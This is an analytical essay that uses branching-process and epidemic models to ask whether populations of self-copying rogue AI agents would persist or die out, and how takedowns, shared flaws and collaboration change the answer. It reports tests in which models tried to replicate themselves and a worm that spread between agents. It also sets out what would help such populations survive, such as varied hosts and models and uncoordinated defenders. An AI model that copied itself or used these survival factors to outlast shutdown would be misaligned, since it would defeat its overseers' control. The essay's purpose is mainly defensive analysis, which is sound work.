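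Agents also have to keep trying to copy themselves. The Palisade paper cites a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. If only half the instances in a population tried, m would be half as large as their copying skill suggests, provided the two halves were otherwise alike. Most of the experiments avoid this problem by telling the agent to copy itself.

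### How long older malware lasts

The best measurements of death rates come from ordinary malware, which people have been counting for decades. The closest match to the household population that Zhou and Freeman imagine is Mirai, which infected cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimated that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and later held fairly steady at 200,000 to 300,000. Mirai was stored only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it. To keep its numbers steady, it had to infect new devices, or reinfect old ones, about as fast as it lost them.

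*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin and colleagues, 2019) measured those losses among customers of an internet provider. When the provider cut infected customers off from most of the internet and told them why, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. Email warnings made no visible difference. Among customers who received no warning, 58% to 74% of infections still disappeared. If those figures also cover 14 days, the death rate was between 0.06 and 0.10 per day, and an infection lasted 10 to 16 days on average.

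In that study's laboratory tests, vulnerable devices were reinfected within minutes, yet only 5% of the customers who had removed the infection were reinfected in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues looked for an explanation of this difference but didn't find a satisfactory one. An estimate of Mirai's birth rate from the laboratory alone would have been badly wrong, which is a good reason to be careful with birth rates from FakeCorp, the 33-machine network that Guan and colleagues built.

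Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers from 2008, lasted far longer. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the addresses the worm used to receive instructions. In the paper's data, national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect, and the worm disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Surviving copies could still spread, so the rate of decline was the death rate minus the birth rate, and the death rate must have been somewhat higher than the decline.

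Reboots probably matter less for an AI agent on an ordinary server than they did for Mirai. A reboot erased Mirai, but the agent's files stay on the disk and it may start again afterwards. Whether anyone has a reason to remove the program matters more. Conficker lasted partly because it did so little by then that owners and internet providers had few reasons to remove it. A running language model fills a device's memory and keeps its processor busy, so the owner of a $55 TV box would probably notice that films had stopped playing, even without knowing why. An agent that rents its server must also pay for it, which Mirai and Conficker never had to do.

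Combining FakeCorp's birth rate of 0.26 per day with Mirai's death rates gives an m of roughly 2.6 to 4.3. I wouldn't put much weight on that range, because the birth rate comes from an undefended network where every machine was vulnerable, and the death rates come from a small program that most victims hadn't noticed.

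## When many copies fail at once

A population with a million members and a healthy growth rate can still be close to extinction if one cause can kill them all. The rule that the lines of N founders all die out with probability qᴺ assumes that the lines fail independently. For a hundred instances of the 5% agent, whose q is 0.8, the rule gives an extinction probability of about two in ten billion. That figure is unreliable for a hundred identical programs that rely on one supplier, because they could all fail together.

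Copies of an agent can share a permanent flaw, such as a weakness to a particular trick. They can share changing conditions, such as server prices, that help or hurt all of them at once. Many can also be lost suddenly in a coordinated takedown. Extra copies don't protect against a fatal shared flaw, and they help much less against bad conditions and takedowns than qᴺ implies.

### A flaw in every copy

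Let w be the chance that an agent has a flaw that will eventually kill every copy of it. For example, all the copies might depend on a piece of software that its maker is about to withdraw. If the flaw exists, the population dies out whatever its size. If it doesn't, which has a chance of 1 − w, the lines fail independently and all N of them end with chance qᴺ. So

chance of extinction = w + (1 − w)qᴺ.

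With w = 0.3 and q = 0.8, a single founder's line dies out 86% of the time. The risk of extinction falls to 38% with ten founders, 31% with twenty and 30% with a hundred. Adding more founders leaves it at about 30%, because the second term is already close to zero and the first doesn't depend on N.

In the earlier example, where 100 people each release a twelve-copy agent, the same flaw would lower the chance that at least one line lasts from 97% to 68%.

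Here w measures uncertainty about a fixed fact. If people released the same agent a hundred times, the flaw would end all of the lines or none of them, rather than about thirty. A long record of survival is reassuring only if the flaw would have caused failures by now. A million instances that have never met the fatal situation provide no more evidence of safety than one such instance.

Anything that permanently lowers m to 1 or less for every copy will also make the population die out eventually, although this could take months or years if the population is large.

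### Conditions that change for everyone

*On Branching Processes in Random Environments* (Smith and Wilkinson, 1969) studies populations whose conditions change at random from one generation to the next. All members of a generation face the same conditions, so they have the same mean number of offspring, m, but m may differ in the next generation. Extinction is certain if the average of log m is zero or less. If it is above zero, the population can last, as long as conditions that leave almost no members with offspring are rare enough.

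We use the logarithm of m because growth factors multiply from one generation to the next. Suppose m is 3 in a good generation and 0.2 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The mean of m is 1.6, so the expected population grows by 60% per generation. But one good and one bad generation together multiply the population by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The average of ln m is (ln 3 + ln 0.2)/2, or about −0.26, which is negative, so extinction is certain.

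After 20 generations, ten good and ten bad, 1,000 founders would have about six descendants. The expected number across all possible histories is about 12 million, but about 87% of that comes from histories with at least 18 good generations, which have a probability of about 1 in 5,000. For the population to have any chance of lasting, m would have to be above one third in the bad generations.

The damage comes from all the instances having bad luck at the same time. If each instance independently had an even chance of an m of 3 or 0.2, the mean of 1.6 would be a fair guide and the population could last. The twelve-copy agent can survive a 90% failure rate because its copies fail independently.

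Even above the threshold, extra founders give less protection when many copies can fail at once. If copies fail independently, the extinction risk is qᴺ, so doubling the number of founders squares it, and a risk of 1% becomes 0.01%. *The asymptotic behaviour of extinction probability in the Smith–Wilkinson branching process* (2016) shows that if some of the possible conditions push m below 1, the risk falls only as a power of the number of founders. Each doubling then cuts the risk by roughly the same proportion, which may be small.

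### Sudden mass losses

A takedown is an extreme bad condition that lasts only a moment. Hermann and Pfaffelhuber (2018), in *Markov branching processes with disasters*, analyse populations that suffer such events at random times. Their examples include floods, droughts and antibiotics. In their model, each individual independently survives an event with the same probability, which we write as s (not the s of the generating function). We call these events purges and write c for their average number per day.

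Over a long time t, births and ordinary deaths multiply the population by about e^((λ − μ)t). There are about ct purges in that time, and each multiplies it by s, so together they multiply it by s^(ct), which is the same as e^(ct ln s). The population can therefore last only if

λ − μ + c ln s > 0.

Since s is below 1, ln s is negative, and the last term is the amount by which the purges reduce growth. This is the continuous-time version of Smith and Wilkinson's rule.

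A population with λ = 1.25 and μ = 1 per day has a net growth rate of 0.25 per day. If purges come every ten days on average and each removes 90% of instances, the left side is 0.25 − 0.23 = 0.02 and the population can last. If each removes 95%, the left side is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 and extinction is certain. In ten days the population typically grows about twelvefold, which is enough to recover from a tenfold cut but not from a twentyfold one.

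The expected size does not show this. With purges of 95% at random times, the expected size still grows by more than 15% a day, because it averages in a few lucky histories with hardly any purges. Extinction can also be slow. By Hermann and Pfaffelhuber's formula, the chance that a line is still running halves only about every 16 months in the long run.

Just above the threshold, survival is possible but unlikely. One founder's line lasts with chance

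1 − (μ + c ln(1/s))/λ,

which for purges of 90% is 1.6%, compared with 20% if there were no purges. The table uses the same rates to compare the chance that the whole population eventually dies out under different assumptions, if nothing limits its size.

| Founders | Independent failures | 30% chance of a fatal shared flaw | Purges of 90%, every ten days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% | 98% |
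| 10 | 11% | 38% | 90% |
| 100 | 2 in ten billion | 30% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 30% | 41% |

A population that starts with a million instances still dies out about 40% of the time, because purges sometimes come in clusters. Three purges in quick succession leave one instance in a thousand, and a few such clusters can wipe out almost any population. If the purges came exactly every ten days, the threshold would be the same, but a population of a million would almost certainly survive because it would always have time to recover between them. Defenders who can carry out only a fixed number of purges may therefore do better to space them irregularly.

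In the model, every purge removes the same share of instances. If the survivors pass on to their copies whatever saved them, later purges will remove a smaller share.

No growth rate can satisfy the condition if a purge removes every copy, because ln s falls without limit as s approaches zero. If such a purge happens once in ten years on average, a population has at most a 37% chance of lasting ten years and less than a 1% chance of lasting fifty. If the chance of total loss is at least 1% every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of lasting n years is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

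Watson and Galton's argument was wrong for surnames, but it holds here because this risk never drops below 1%. It would no longer hold if a population could grow or spread until no single event could reach all of it.

### Do copies of one model fail together?

Several studies have measured how often AI instances fail at the same tasks, though nobody has measured how often they die together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt 500 software problems ten times each. An agent running the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of them per attempt. If the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts would all fail on fewer than 1% of problems. In the experiment, all five failed on 24% and all five succeeded on 49%, so five copies given the same problem would all fail or all succeed about three-quarters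 of the time.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues found much the same in two other models (*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, 2026). Over ten attempts at each of 500 problems, one model got the same result every time on 59% of problems and the other on 65%. In a separate collection of runs by 17 models, about 70% of the variation in outcomes was between pairings of model and task, and about 30% was between repeated runs of the same pairing. The variation between repeated runs looks much like luck, because monitoring programs given the first steps of a run could barely predict whether it would do better or worse than other runs by the same model on the same task.

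A stronger model's copies don't necessarily fail more independently. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model each infer what a teammate was trying to do. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and a single copy of the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. If errors were independent, all three copies would have been wrong 3.4% of the time for the weaker model and 0.15% for the stronger one. The actual rates were 16% and 9%. By this measure, three copies of the weaker model are equivalent to about 1.6 independent copies, and three copies of the stronger model to about 1.1. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but all three copies share most of the mistakes it still makes.

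Giving copies different instructions may not help much either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used data from 53 graduate students who wrote their own prompts and asked a model each question 50 times. On 28% of a set of hard science questions, gpt-4.1 gave mostly the same answer and was mostly wrong for every student who tried the question. Some of these cases are weak evidence about the model's knowledge, because a few questions seem to have faulty answer keys and the model tended to avoid option D. But that tendency is also a flaw that every copy shares.

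Every copy in these tests got the same question, whereas instances in a real population would mostly meet different problems at different times. The results therefore probably overstate how often copies would die together by accident. They are a better guide to what happens when someone chooses the problem, because a scammer or defender who finds a trick that works on one copy can try it on all the others.

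And since a failed task is not a death, a whole population can fail together and lose nothing but time.

### WannaCry and Emotet

Ordinary malware has already had mass failures of this kind. The WannaCry worm began to spread on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. When a copy started, it tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address the same day, before he knew what that would do. After that, most new copies shut down as soon as they started.

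WannaCry had this flaw from its first copy, and having many copies did not protect it. Someone who correctly measured its birth and death rates that morning could still have made a very poor forecast. The address mainly stopped births, since a copy already running could continue until its machine restarted.

It didn't stop every copy. Copies on networks that blocked access to the address got no answer and kept spreading, and altered versions without a working check appeared within days. More than a year later, a variant halted production at the chipmaker TSMC.

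Emotet's weak point was central control. Its copies took instructions from a network of servers, so the police who seized those servers in January 2021 could reach nearly the whole population at once. They then used the servers to send infected computers a file that would remove the program on 25 April. In the model, s was close to zero, so Emotet's earlier growth rate no longer mattered.

Emotet returned that November, when people who still had the code used another botnet, TrickBot, to install it on new machines. The new population grew from these installations, not from a few hidden survivors of the old one. Someone could similarly restart an AI lineage from saved weights.

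An AI lineage could have weak points of both kinds. Its copies might share one wallet, as in the early populations that Qu and colleagues expect, or depend on one company for access to a model. Whoever controls the wallet or the model could stop many copies at once, as the police did with Emotet.

### What variety can prevent

Someone who thinks AI populations would be robust can reply that copies needn't be so alike. Language models' outputs are partly random, instances can run in many different places, and a lineage can use several models. Each of these helps against only some shared causes of death.

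Randomness can help keep a flaw in a model's behaviour from making every copy fail at once. Repeated runs gave different results even when Bjarnason and colleagues turned the models' randomness setting down to zero. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) studied a more serious failure, in which an agent makes an unauthorised and irreversible change to a company's records. Over 2,128 runs with nine models, no model made such a change on every run of any task. The most capable model did so on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs.

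If a mistake like that were fatal and a hundred copies each met the same situation once, about 16 would die and 84 would survive. If each copy met the situation 20 times, only about three would be left. Because the failures are random, they raise the death rate instead of killing most copies at once, and the population can survive that if it copies itself fast enough. But Khurdi's result rests on only 20 pairings of model and task that produced any damage, so as many as one in seven such pairings could still fail every time. The coding results suggest that models do fail some problems on nearly every attempt.

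Randomness also lets later copies try something new, as when Guan and colleagues' worms retried machines with a different approach. Randomness doesn't help when a hosting company closes an account or a server's price doubles, because those events don't depend on what the copy decides.

Using varied hosts helps with exactly those events. If the earlier population, whose m is 3 or 0.2 with equal chance, spreads its members evenly over two hosting companies whose conditions vary independently, both hosts are good a quarter of the time and m is 3, both are bad a quarter of the time and m is 0.2, and otherwise m is 1.6. The average of ln m rises from −0.26 to about +0.11, so a population that was certain to die out can last.

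Something similar happens with purges. If each of the two companies removes 95% of its own instances every ten days on average, but at separate times, each purge spares 52.5% of the whole population. Purges are twice as frequent, but the condition becomes 0.25 + 0.2 × ln 0.525, or about 0.12, which is well above zero. Defenders may therefore achieve far less by acting separately than by acting on the same day. Both calculations assume that the instances spread out evenly again after each setback, which takes time and money.

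Using more hosting companies would not protect the copies from a flaw in the model they all run. The lineage would need to run different models to reduce that risk. If two models each had a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be only 9%. However, the evidence suggests that their flaws would not be independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) scored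 38 models by how differently they wrote and found that choosing dissimilar models can reduce shared errors. Shared errors exceeded chance in the least similar pairs by about half as much as in the most similar pairs.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives some reasons why even agents built on different models can fail together. They often share a prompt, a source of information and much of their training data. The task can be another cause, because an obstacle that is hard for everyone will stop many kinds of agent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) collected 48 programs that various AI agents had written to the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance, and many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were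 hard or ambiguous. A 1986 experiment had found the same tendency to fail together in programs written by people.

Still, partial independence helps. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. In a similar study with twelve models, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting achieved about 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt, so a lineage whose copies differ only in their instructions would probably gain little from voting.

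A population persists if even one copy survives, so a majority vote is a harsher test than the one a population faces. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, which was worse than the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question were a lethal hazard and each model a branch of the lineage, nearly every hazard would leave at least one branch alive.

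Facing only one trap in a lifetime would be a mild test, however, and some traps make every model fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A standard estimate, based on how often pairs of models fail together, predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% comes from just 17 problems, but Chen also proves that no estimate based on pairs can reliably predict how often all the models fail together.

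To find the risk of losing every instance at once, a researcher has to count how often they all fail together, because checking them in pairs isn't enough. Suppose three instances each fail half the time. The first two fail independently, and the third fails exactly when the first two have the same outcome. Any two of them look independent, but all three fail together 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. If the third instead fails exactly when the first two have different outcomes, each pair still looks independent, but the three never all fail together.

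Suppose a lineage uses two models, each with a 30% chance of being doomed. If there is a 20% chance of a flaw that both models share, and the rest of each model's risk is independent, both are doomed about 21% of the time. That chance would be 30% if all the risk were shared and 9% if none were. Adding a third or fourth model with the same shared risk could not bring it below 20%.

A second model is also useful only if it can keep the lineage going by itself. The most capable models are the most likely to manage that, but Kim and colleagues found that their errors are also the most alike. A weaker model might fail in different ways but still be unable to sustain the lineage. One of the Qwen models in the Palisade tests didn't copy itself once in 25 runs, so a lineage with only that model left would probably die out.

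## How population size changes growth and loss

An instance's chances of copying itself and of dying may depend on how many other instances there are. As a population grows, it uses up the machines it can run on and becomes easier to detect, and both effects slow its growth. Collaboration between instances has the opposite effect, so a thousand instances might multiply where ten of the same kind would die out.

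### A limited supply of hosts

Suppose only K machines, or hosts, can run an instance, and each can run only one. When instances occupy N hosts, an attempt to copy to a random host succeeds with probability 1 − N/K. The population therefore gains members at a rate of λN(1 − N/K) and loses them at a rate of μN. If every other host were empty, an instance would copy itself at rate λ and make an average of m = λ/μ copies in its lifetime.

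Epidemiologists call this the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, because people who recover can catch the disease again at once, just as an emptied host can take a new instance. According to *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (Brightwell, House and Luczak, 2013), Feller first formulated the model in 1939, and ecologists also use it for colonies that spread among habitat patches.

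If m is above 1, gains and losses balance when

N = K(1 − 1/m).

With m = 1.25 and 1,000 hosts, this steady level is 200 instances. Four-fifths of the hosts are then empty, but a fifth of copying attempts hit an occupied host, which lowers the average number of copies per instance from 1.25 to 1.

The population could recover from a large loss at that point, even though an observer who measured its births and deaths might conclude that it was close to extinction. If defenders removed 180 of the 200 instances, nearly every host would be empty, and the average number of new instances each remaining one produces would return almost to 1.25. If instances live for a day on average, the population would be back to half its old size in about nine days, with less than a 2% chance of dying out first. Such crowding probably helps explain why the worms in Guan and colleagues' experiment spread more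 slowly as they filled their network.

The model assumes that a host is available again as soon as it is emptied. This assumption fits rented servers, which the next customer can hire at once, better than hijacked machines, because an owner who removes an instance may also fix the weakness that let it in. If every owner did so, each host could only ever take one instance, and the population would eventually run out of hosts.

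### How long a full population lasts

In this model the population is certain to die out eventually, however large m is. At any size, every instance might die before any of them makes a copy. Because the population can never exceed K, the chance of this never falls below a fixed minimum, so given unlimited time it will happen. A population with unlimited hosts can avoid extinction by growing until that chance is negligible.

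But the wait may be extremely long. Andersson and Djehiche (1998) derived an approximation for the average time to extinction of a population that has settled at its steady level. As Clancy and Tjia (2017) give it in *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models*, with this section's symbols, it is

(1/μ) × √(2π/K) × m/(m − 1)² × e^(K(ln m − 1 + 1/m)).

For m = 1.25, the expression ln m − 1 + 1/m is about 0.0231. With 1,000 hosts, the exponent is 23.1, and e^23.1 is about 11 billion. The factors multiplying it, apart from 1/μ, come to about 1.6, so the population lasts about 18 billion average lifetimes. If an instance lives for a day on average, that is 49 million years.

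Foxall (2018), in *Extinction time of the logistic process*, found gaps in the 1998 proof but proved the same formula in a different way. He also showed that a limit on hosts hardly changes the risk of early extinction. When K is large and the number of founders, N, is small, the chance that they fail to reach the steady level is (1/m)ᴺ, the same as with unlimited hosts. A single founder with m = 1.25 therefore has an 80% chance of leaving no lasting line and a 20% chance of starting one that could outlive its hosts.

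Because K is in the exponent, modest changes in the number of hosts or in m have huge effects. The table assumes that instances live for a day on average.

| Hosts | m | Steady level | Average time to extinction by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 200 | about 50 million years |
| 500 | 1.25 | 100 | about 700 years |
| 250 | 1.25 | 50 | about 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 91 | 2 to 3 years |

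So defenders can make extinction likely within a few years even if m stays above 1. In this example, they could do it by lowering m from 1.25 to 1.1 or by closing three-quarters of the hosts.

The time to extinction would be hard to estimate by watching a population. With 1,000 hosts and m = 1.25, the number of instances would nearly always stay between about 145 and 255. Clancy and Tjia tested a popular shortcut that treats extinction as an unusually large version of these ordinary fluctuations, and found it very inaccurate. In this case, it overestimates the time to extinction by a factor of nearly 300.

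The formula accounts only for the independent luck of each instance, so fifty million years is also not a forecast. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, explain that in a stable environment the average time to extinction grows exponentially with the steady level. If conditions vary slightly for all members at once, the time grows more slowly but still exponentially. If conditions vary strongly and change quickly, the time may grow only as a power of the steady level, so doubling the population might only double the time. A large population that has reached its steady level is much more likely to end through a shared failure than through a run of separate deaths.

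### AgentWorm and two meanings of R₀

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the SIS model to a program that spreads among agents built on OpenClaw. The program takes over running agents instead of starting new ones, but each infected agent can infect others, so an infection counts as a birth. In 2,250 trials with five language models, the program completed its full cycle 40% of the time with the most resistant model and 84% of the time with the least resistant.

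To project these results onto the roughly 40,000 active OpenClaw agents, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction. They multiplied five by the success rate and called the result R₀, which ranged from 2.00 to 4.20. These figures count new infections per cycle, whereas epidemiologists use R₀ for the average number of people that one case infects over the whole infection, which corresponds to m. In the main projection, people clean up only 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average and has many more chances to spread.

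The paper also calculates a ratio that takes account of clean-up. If an infected agent infects R others per cycle and people clean up a share c of infected agents, the equivalent continuous rates are

λ = ln(1 + R) and μ = −ln(1 − c).

With c = 0.05, m = λ/μ ranges from 21 to 32. (Multiplying 2.00 infections by 20 cycles would give 40. The ratio is lower because, in continuous time, newly infected agents begin to infect others within the same cycle.)

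Zhang and colleagues write that any R₀ above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, which would be right for infections per lifetime. For infections per cycle, the condition is (1 + R)(1 − c) > 1, as in the tests with periodic termination, where c is now the fraction of infected agents that people clean up each cycle. The threshold for R is 1 only if they clean up exactly half. If they clean up 5%, R has to exceed only about 0.05, and if they clean up 80%, it has to exceed 4.

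| New infections per cycle (R) | Share cleaned up per cycle | m | Steady share of agents infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.20 (least resistant model, five contacts) | 5% | 32 | 97% |
| 4.20 | 50% | 2.4 | 58% |
| 2.00 (most resistant model, five contacts) | 5% | 21 | 95% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 1.6 | 37% |
| 0.63 (average model, one contact) | 5% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 0.63 | 50% | 0.7 | none |

The last two rows have the same R, below 1, but the program takes over nine-tenths of the agents at the lower clean-up rate and dies out at the higher one.

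Zhang and colleagues conclude that more frequent clean-up could not prevent a large outbreak on its own. That holds for the rates they tried with five contacts, but a high enough rate would end the outbreak in their model. The rate must exceed 67% of infected agents per cycle for the most resistant AI model and 81% for the least resistant. Whether anyone could clean up that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts in practice.

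The projection also assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Real agents probably deal with the same few contacts repeatedly, and an agent can't spread the infection further once all its contacts have it. According to the paper, spread would probably be slower outside the laboratory, where people might notice odd requests and some operators would have stricter settings.

### When instances work together

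In both models, each extra instance makes copying harder for the rest. Crawley and Tanaka's *Ecology of AI Agents* examines the opposite possibility, that instances help one another copy.

If instances work alone, as in the earlier version of the model, whether the population grows doesn't depend on its size. Each attempt's chance of success only has to exceed c/κ, where c is the share of instances lost per round and κ is the average number of copies per success.

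In the collaborative version, all N instances work on a single joint attempt in each round. It succeeds with chance P(N), and a success adds κ copies for every existing instance, or κN in all. The average change per round is then

N × (κP(N) − c),

and the population grows when P(N) is above c/κ. If P(N) rises with N, a group may be too small to grow now but would grow if it were larger.

To get a formula for P(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat adding instances as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each further level of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth. But the number of paths multiplies at every level, so the work required rises exponentially with depth. Combining the two, the chance of failure falls as a power of the work done. If N instances do N times as much useful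 work as one, then

1 − P(N) = (1 − P₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β),

where P₀ is the success rate of a tested group of size N₀. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, and each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

Setting P(N) equal to the required success rate c/κ gives the critical size:

critical size = N₀ × ((1 − P₀)/(1 − c/κ))^(1/β).

In the main example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. Because β is so small, each doubling removes only 2.4% of the remaining failures, and the group has to double almost five times to get from 10% to 20%.

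Suppose κ = 1 and c = 0.2, so a joint success adds as many copies as there are instances, and a fifth of instances die each round.

| Instances working together | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | −19.2% |
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

A population of 1,000 copies of the agent would grow on average, but a laboratory that tested only groups of up to 16 would see the population shrink by a tenth per round and might reasonably think the agent safe.

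### The strong Allee effect

Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. Small animal populations may struggle because their members can't find mates or defend themselves against predators. Méndez, Assaf and colleagues (2018), in *Demographic stochasticity and extinction in populations with Allee effect*, distinguish a weak form, in which a small population grows slowly, from the strong form, in which a population below a critical size shrinks.

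Under the strong form, founders' chances would depend on whether they were released together. When instances are independent, 500 founders have the same chance of starting a lasting line whether one person releases them all or 500 people release one each. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 500 agents released separately would almost certainly all die out, because an agent working alone succeeds less than 1% of the time. If a company lost control of 500 collaborating agents, their population would be just above the critical size.

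A critical size would also change the task for defenders. Segerie worried that a single survivor could restart the spread. But if the critical size were 463, defenders who cut a population from 2,000 to 400 could expect the remaining instances to dwindle even without finding them. Breaking the links between instances might work as well as shutting instances down, since five groups of 400 that can't communicate are each below the critical size.

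The strong Allee effect weakens the argument that rogue agents could survive by hiding in dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Separate cells are harder to find, but they lose the benefits of working together. Only agents that could sustain themselves in small groups would gain from splitting up.

### What chance adds

In Crawley and Tanaka's deterministic equation, a population of 462 always shrinks and one of 464 always grows. If the model includes chance, a population may cross the critical size in either direction. *Pushed beyond the brink (2014)*, a mathematical paper on populations in changing conditions, proves that when nothing limits growth and conditions vary enough, both extinction and unlimited growth are possible from any starting size.

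Chance matters especially in this model because every instance shares the result of the joint attempt. With κ = 1 and c = 0.2, the population grows by 80% after a success and shrinks by 20% after a failure. At the critical size of 463, the expected change is zero. But the most likely outcome of ten rounds is two successes and eight failures, which would leave about 250 instances. The average stays at 463 only because a few lucky populations become very large.

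The rule for conditions that affect every instance at once therefore applies, so a typical population grows only if the average logarithm of its growth factor is above zero. That requires a success rate of about 27.5% instead of 20%, which the group reaches only at about 7,800 instances. Between 463 and about 7,800 instances, the average population size grows even though a typical population shrinks.

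The gap depends on how much the population's size can change in each round. If a success added one copy for every ten instances and only 2% of instances died per round, the required average success rate would still be 20%, but typical populations would start to grow at about 620. Having separate groups make their own attempts would also reduce the effect of luck, but each group would have a lower success rate.

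A population with both a critical size and a ceiling is still certain to die out eventually. Méndez and colleagues model one in which members reproduce alone and in cooperating pairs, and die both naturally and from overcrowding. Chance losses only have to bring such a population down to its critical size, below which it tends to decline anyway, whereas in the SIS model they have to kill every member. The time to extinction therefore depends mainly on how long the population takes to fall from its ceiling to the critical size, as Ovaskainen and Meerson explain.

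### Does one success help everyone?

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a joint success adds copies in proportion to the population. Crawley and Tanaka justify this by imagining a shared barrier, such as a single obstacle to obtaining servers. Once the group gets past it, every instance can set up copies at once.

A success might often yield a fixed amount instead, such as one account with room for 50 copies. The population would then gain 50 × P(N) instances per round on average and lose 0.2N. It could never sustain more than 250 instances, because even certain success would add only 50 per round. With the success rates in the example, gains and losses would balance at about 30 instances. The average population would grow when below that size and shrink when above it, so there would be no critical size or takeoff, even though collaboration would help just as much as before.

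The truth is probably somewhere in between. If a group found a new way to pay for servers, all its members could use it until suitable servers ran short. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that κ would then fall as N grew, which would add a ceiling to their model.

Nobody has measured the collaboration gain for copying. As a check on the formula, Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents at five settings of reasoning effort. β was between 0.025 and 0.069 on a software-security test and between 0.113 and 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches. Each fit used only three data points, and neither test involved adding agents to a population. With these values of β and the rest of the example unchanged, the critical size would range from about 23 to about 1,800.

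Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, but they also cite evidence that coordination can cancel the benefits of extra agents. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms will bring dramatic gains in ability.

An appendix to their paper models several kinds of friction. If useful work grows only as N^0.72, because agents duplicate some of each other's work, the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714. If a bottleneck makes useful work level off, with most of the slowdown coming after about 1,500 agents, the critical size is about 550, but the population can't grow at any size if β is below 0.026. If agents beyond 1,500 unavoidably get in each other's way, so that total work falls, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610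 instances.

### Losses that rise with size

Crawley and Tanaka's constant loss rate is doubtful, because larger populations are harder to hide.

Suppose that the instances in a population don't collaborate, that each makes 1.25 copies a day, and that a lone instance dies at a rate of 1 per day. Suppose also that every additional 1,000 instances raise the death rate by 0.25 per day, because banks and hosting companies investigate more often. Growth stops at 1,000 instances, when the death rate reaches 1.25. If investigators responded twice as strongly to population size, growth would stop at 500.

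But a handful of instances would still average almost 1.25 copies each, because hardly anyone would be looking for them. Detection that responds only to population size therefore limits the harm a population can do but may not eliminate it. A population with a ceiling of 50 would last about two years on average before it died out by chance, and one with a ceiling of 100 would last nearly 300 years. To eradicate either population sooner, defenders would have to keep hunting when few instances were left and the remaining harm no longer seemed to justify the effort.

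In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the same kind of detection lowers the ceiling and raises the critical size. The table keeps κ at 1 and the base loss at 20% per round, then adds losses in proportion to the population.

| Extra losses per round for each 1,000 instances | Sizes at which the average population grows |
|---|---|
| None | above 463 |
| 1 percentage point | about 570 to 7,400 |
| 2 percentage points | about 870 to 2,000 |
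| 2.5 percentage points | none |

Even slightly better detection of large groups would prevent a takeoff here, because the gain from collaboration is so small. At 1,000 instances, raising losses from 20% to 22.5% per round is enough. If collaboration helped more (a larger β), the population could still grow despite higher losses.

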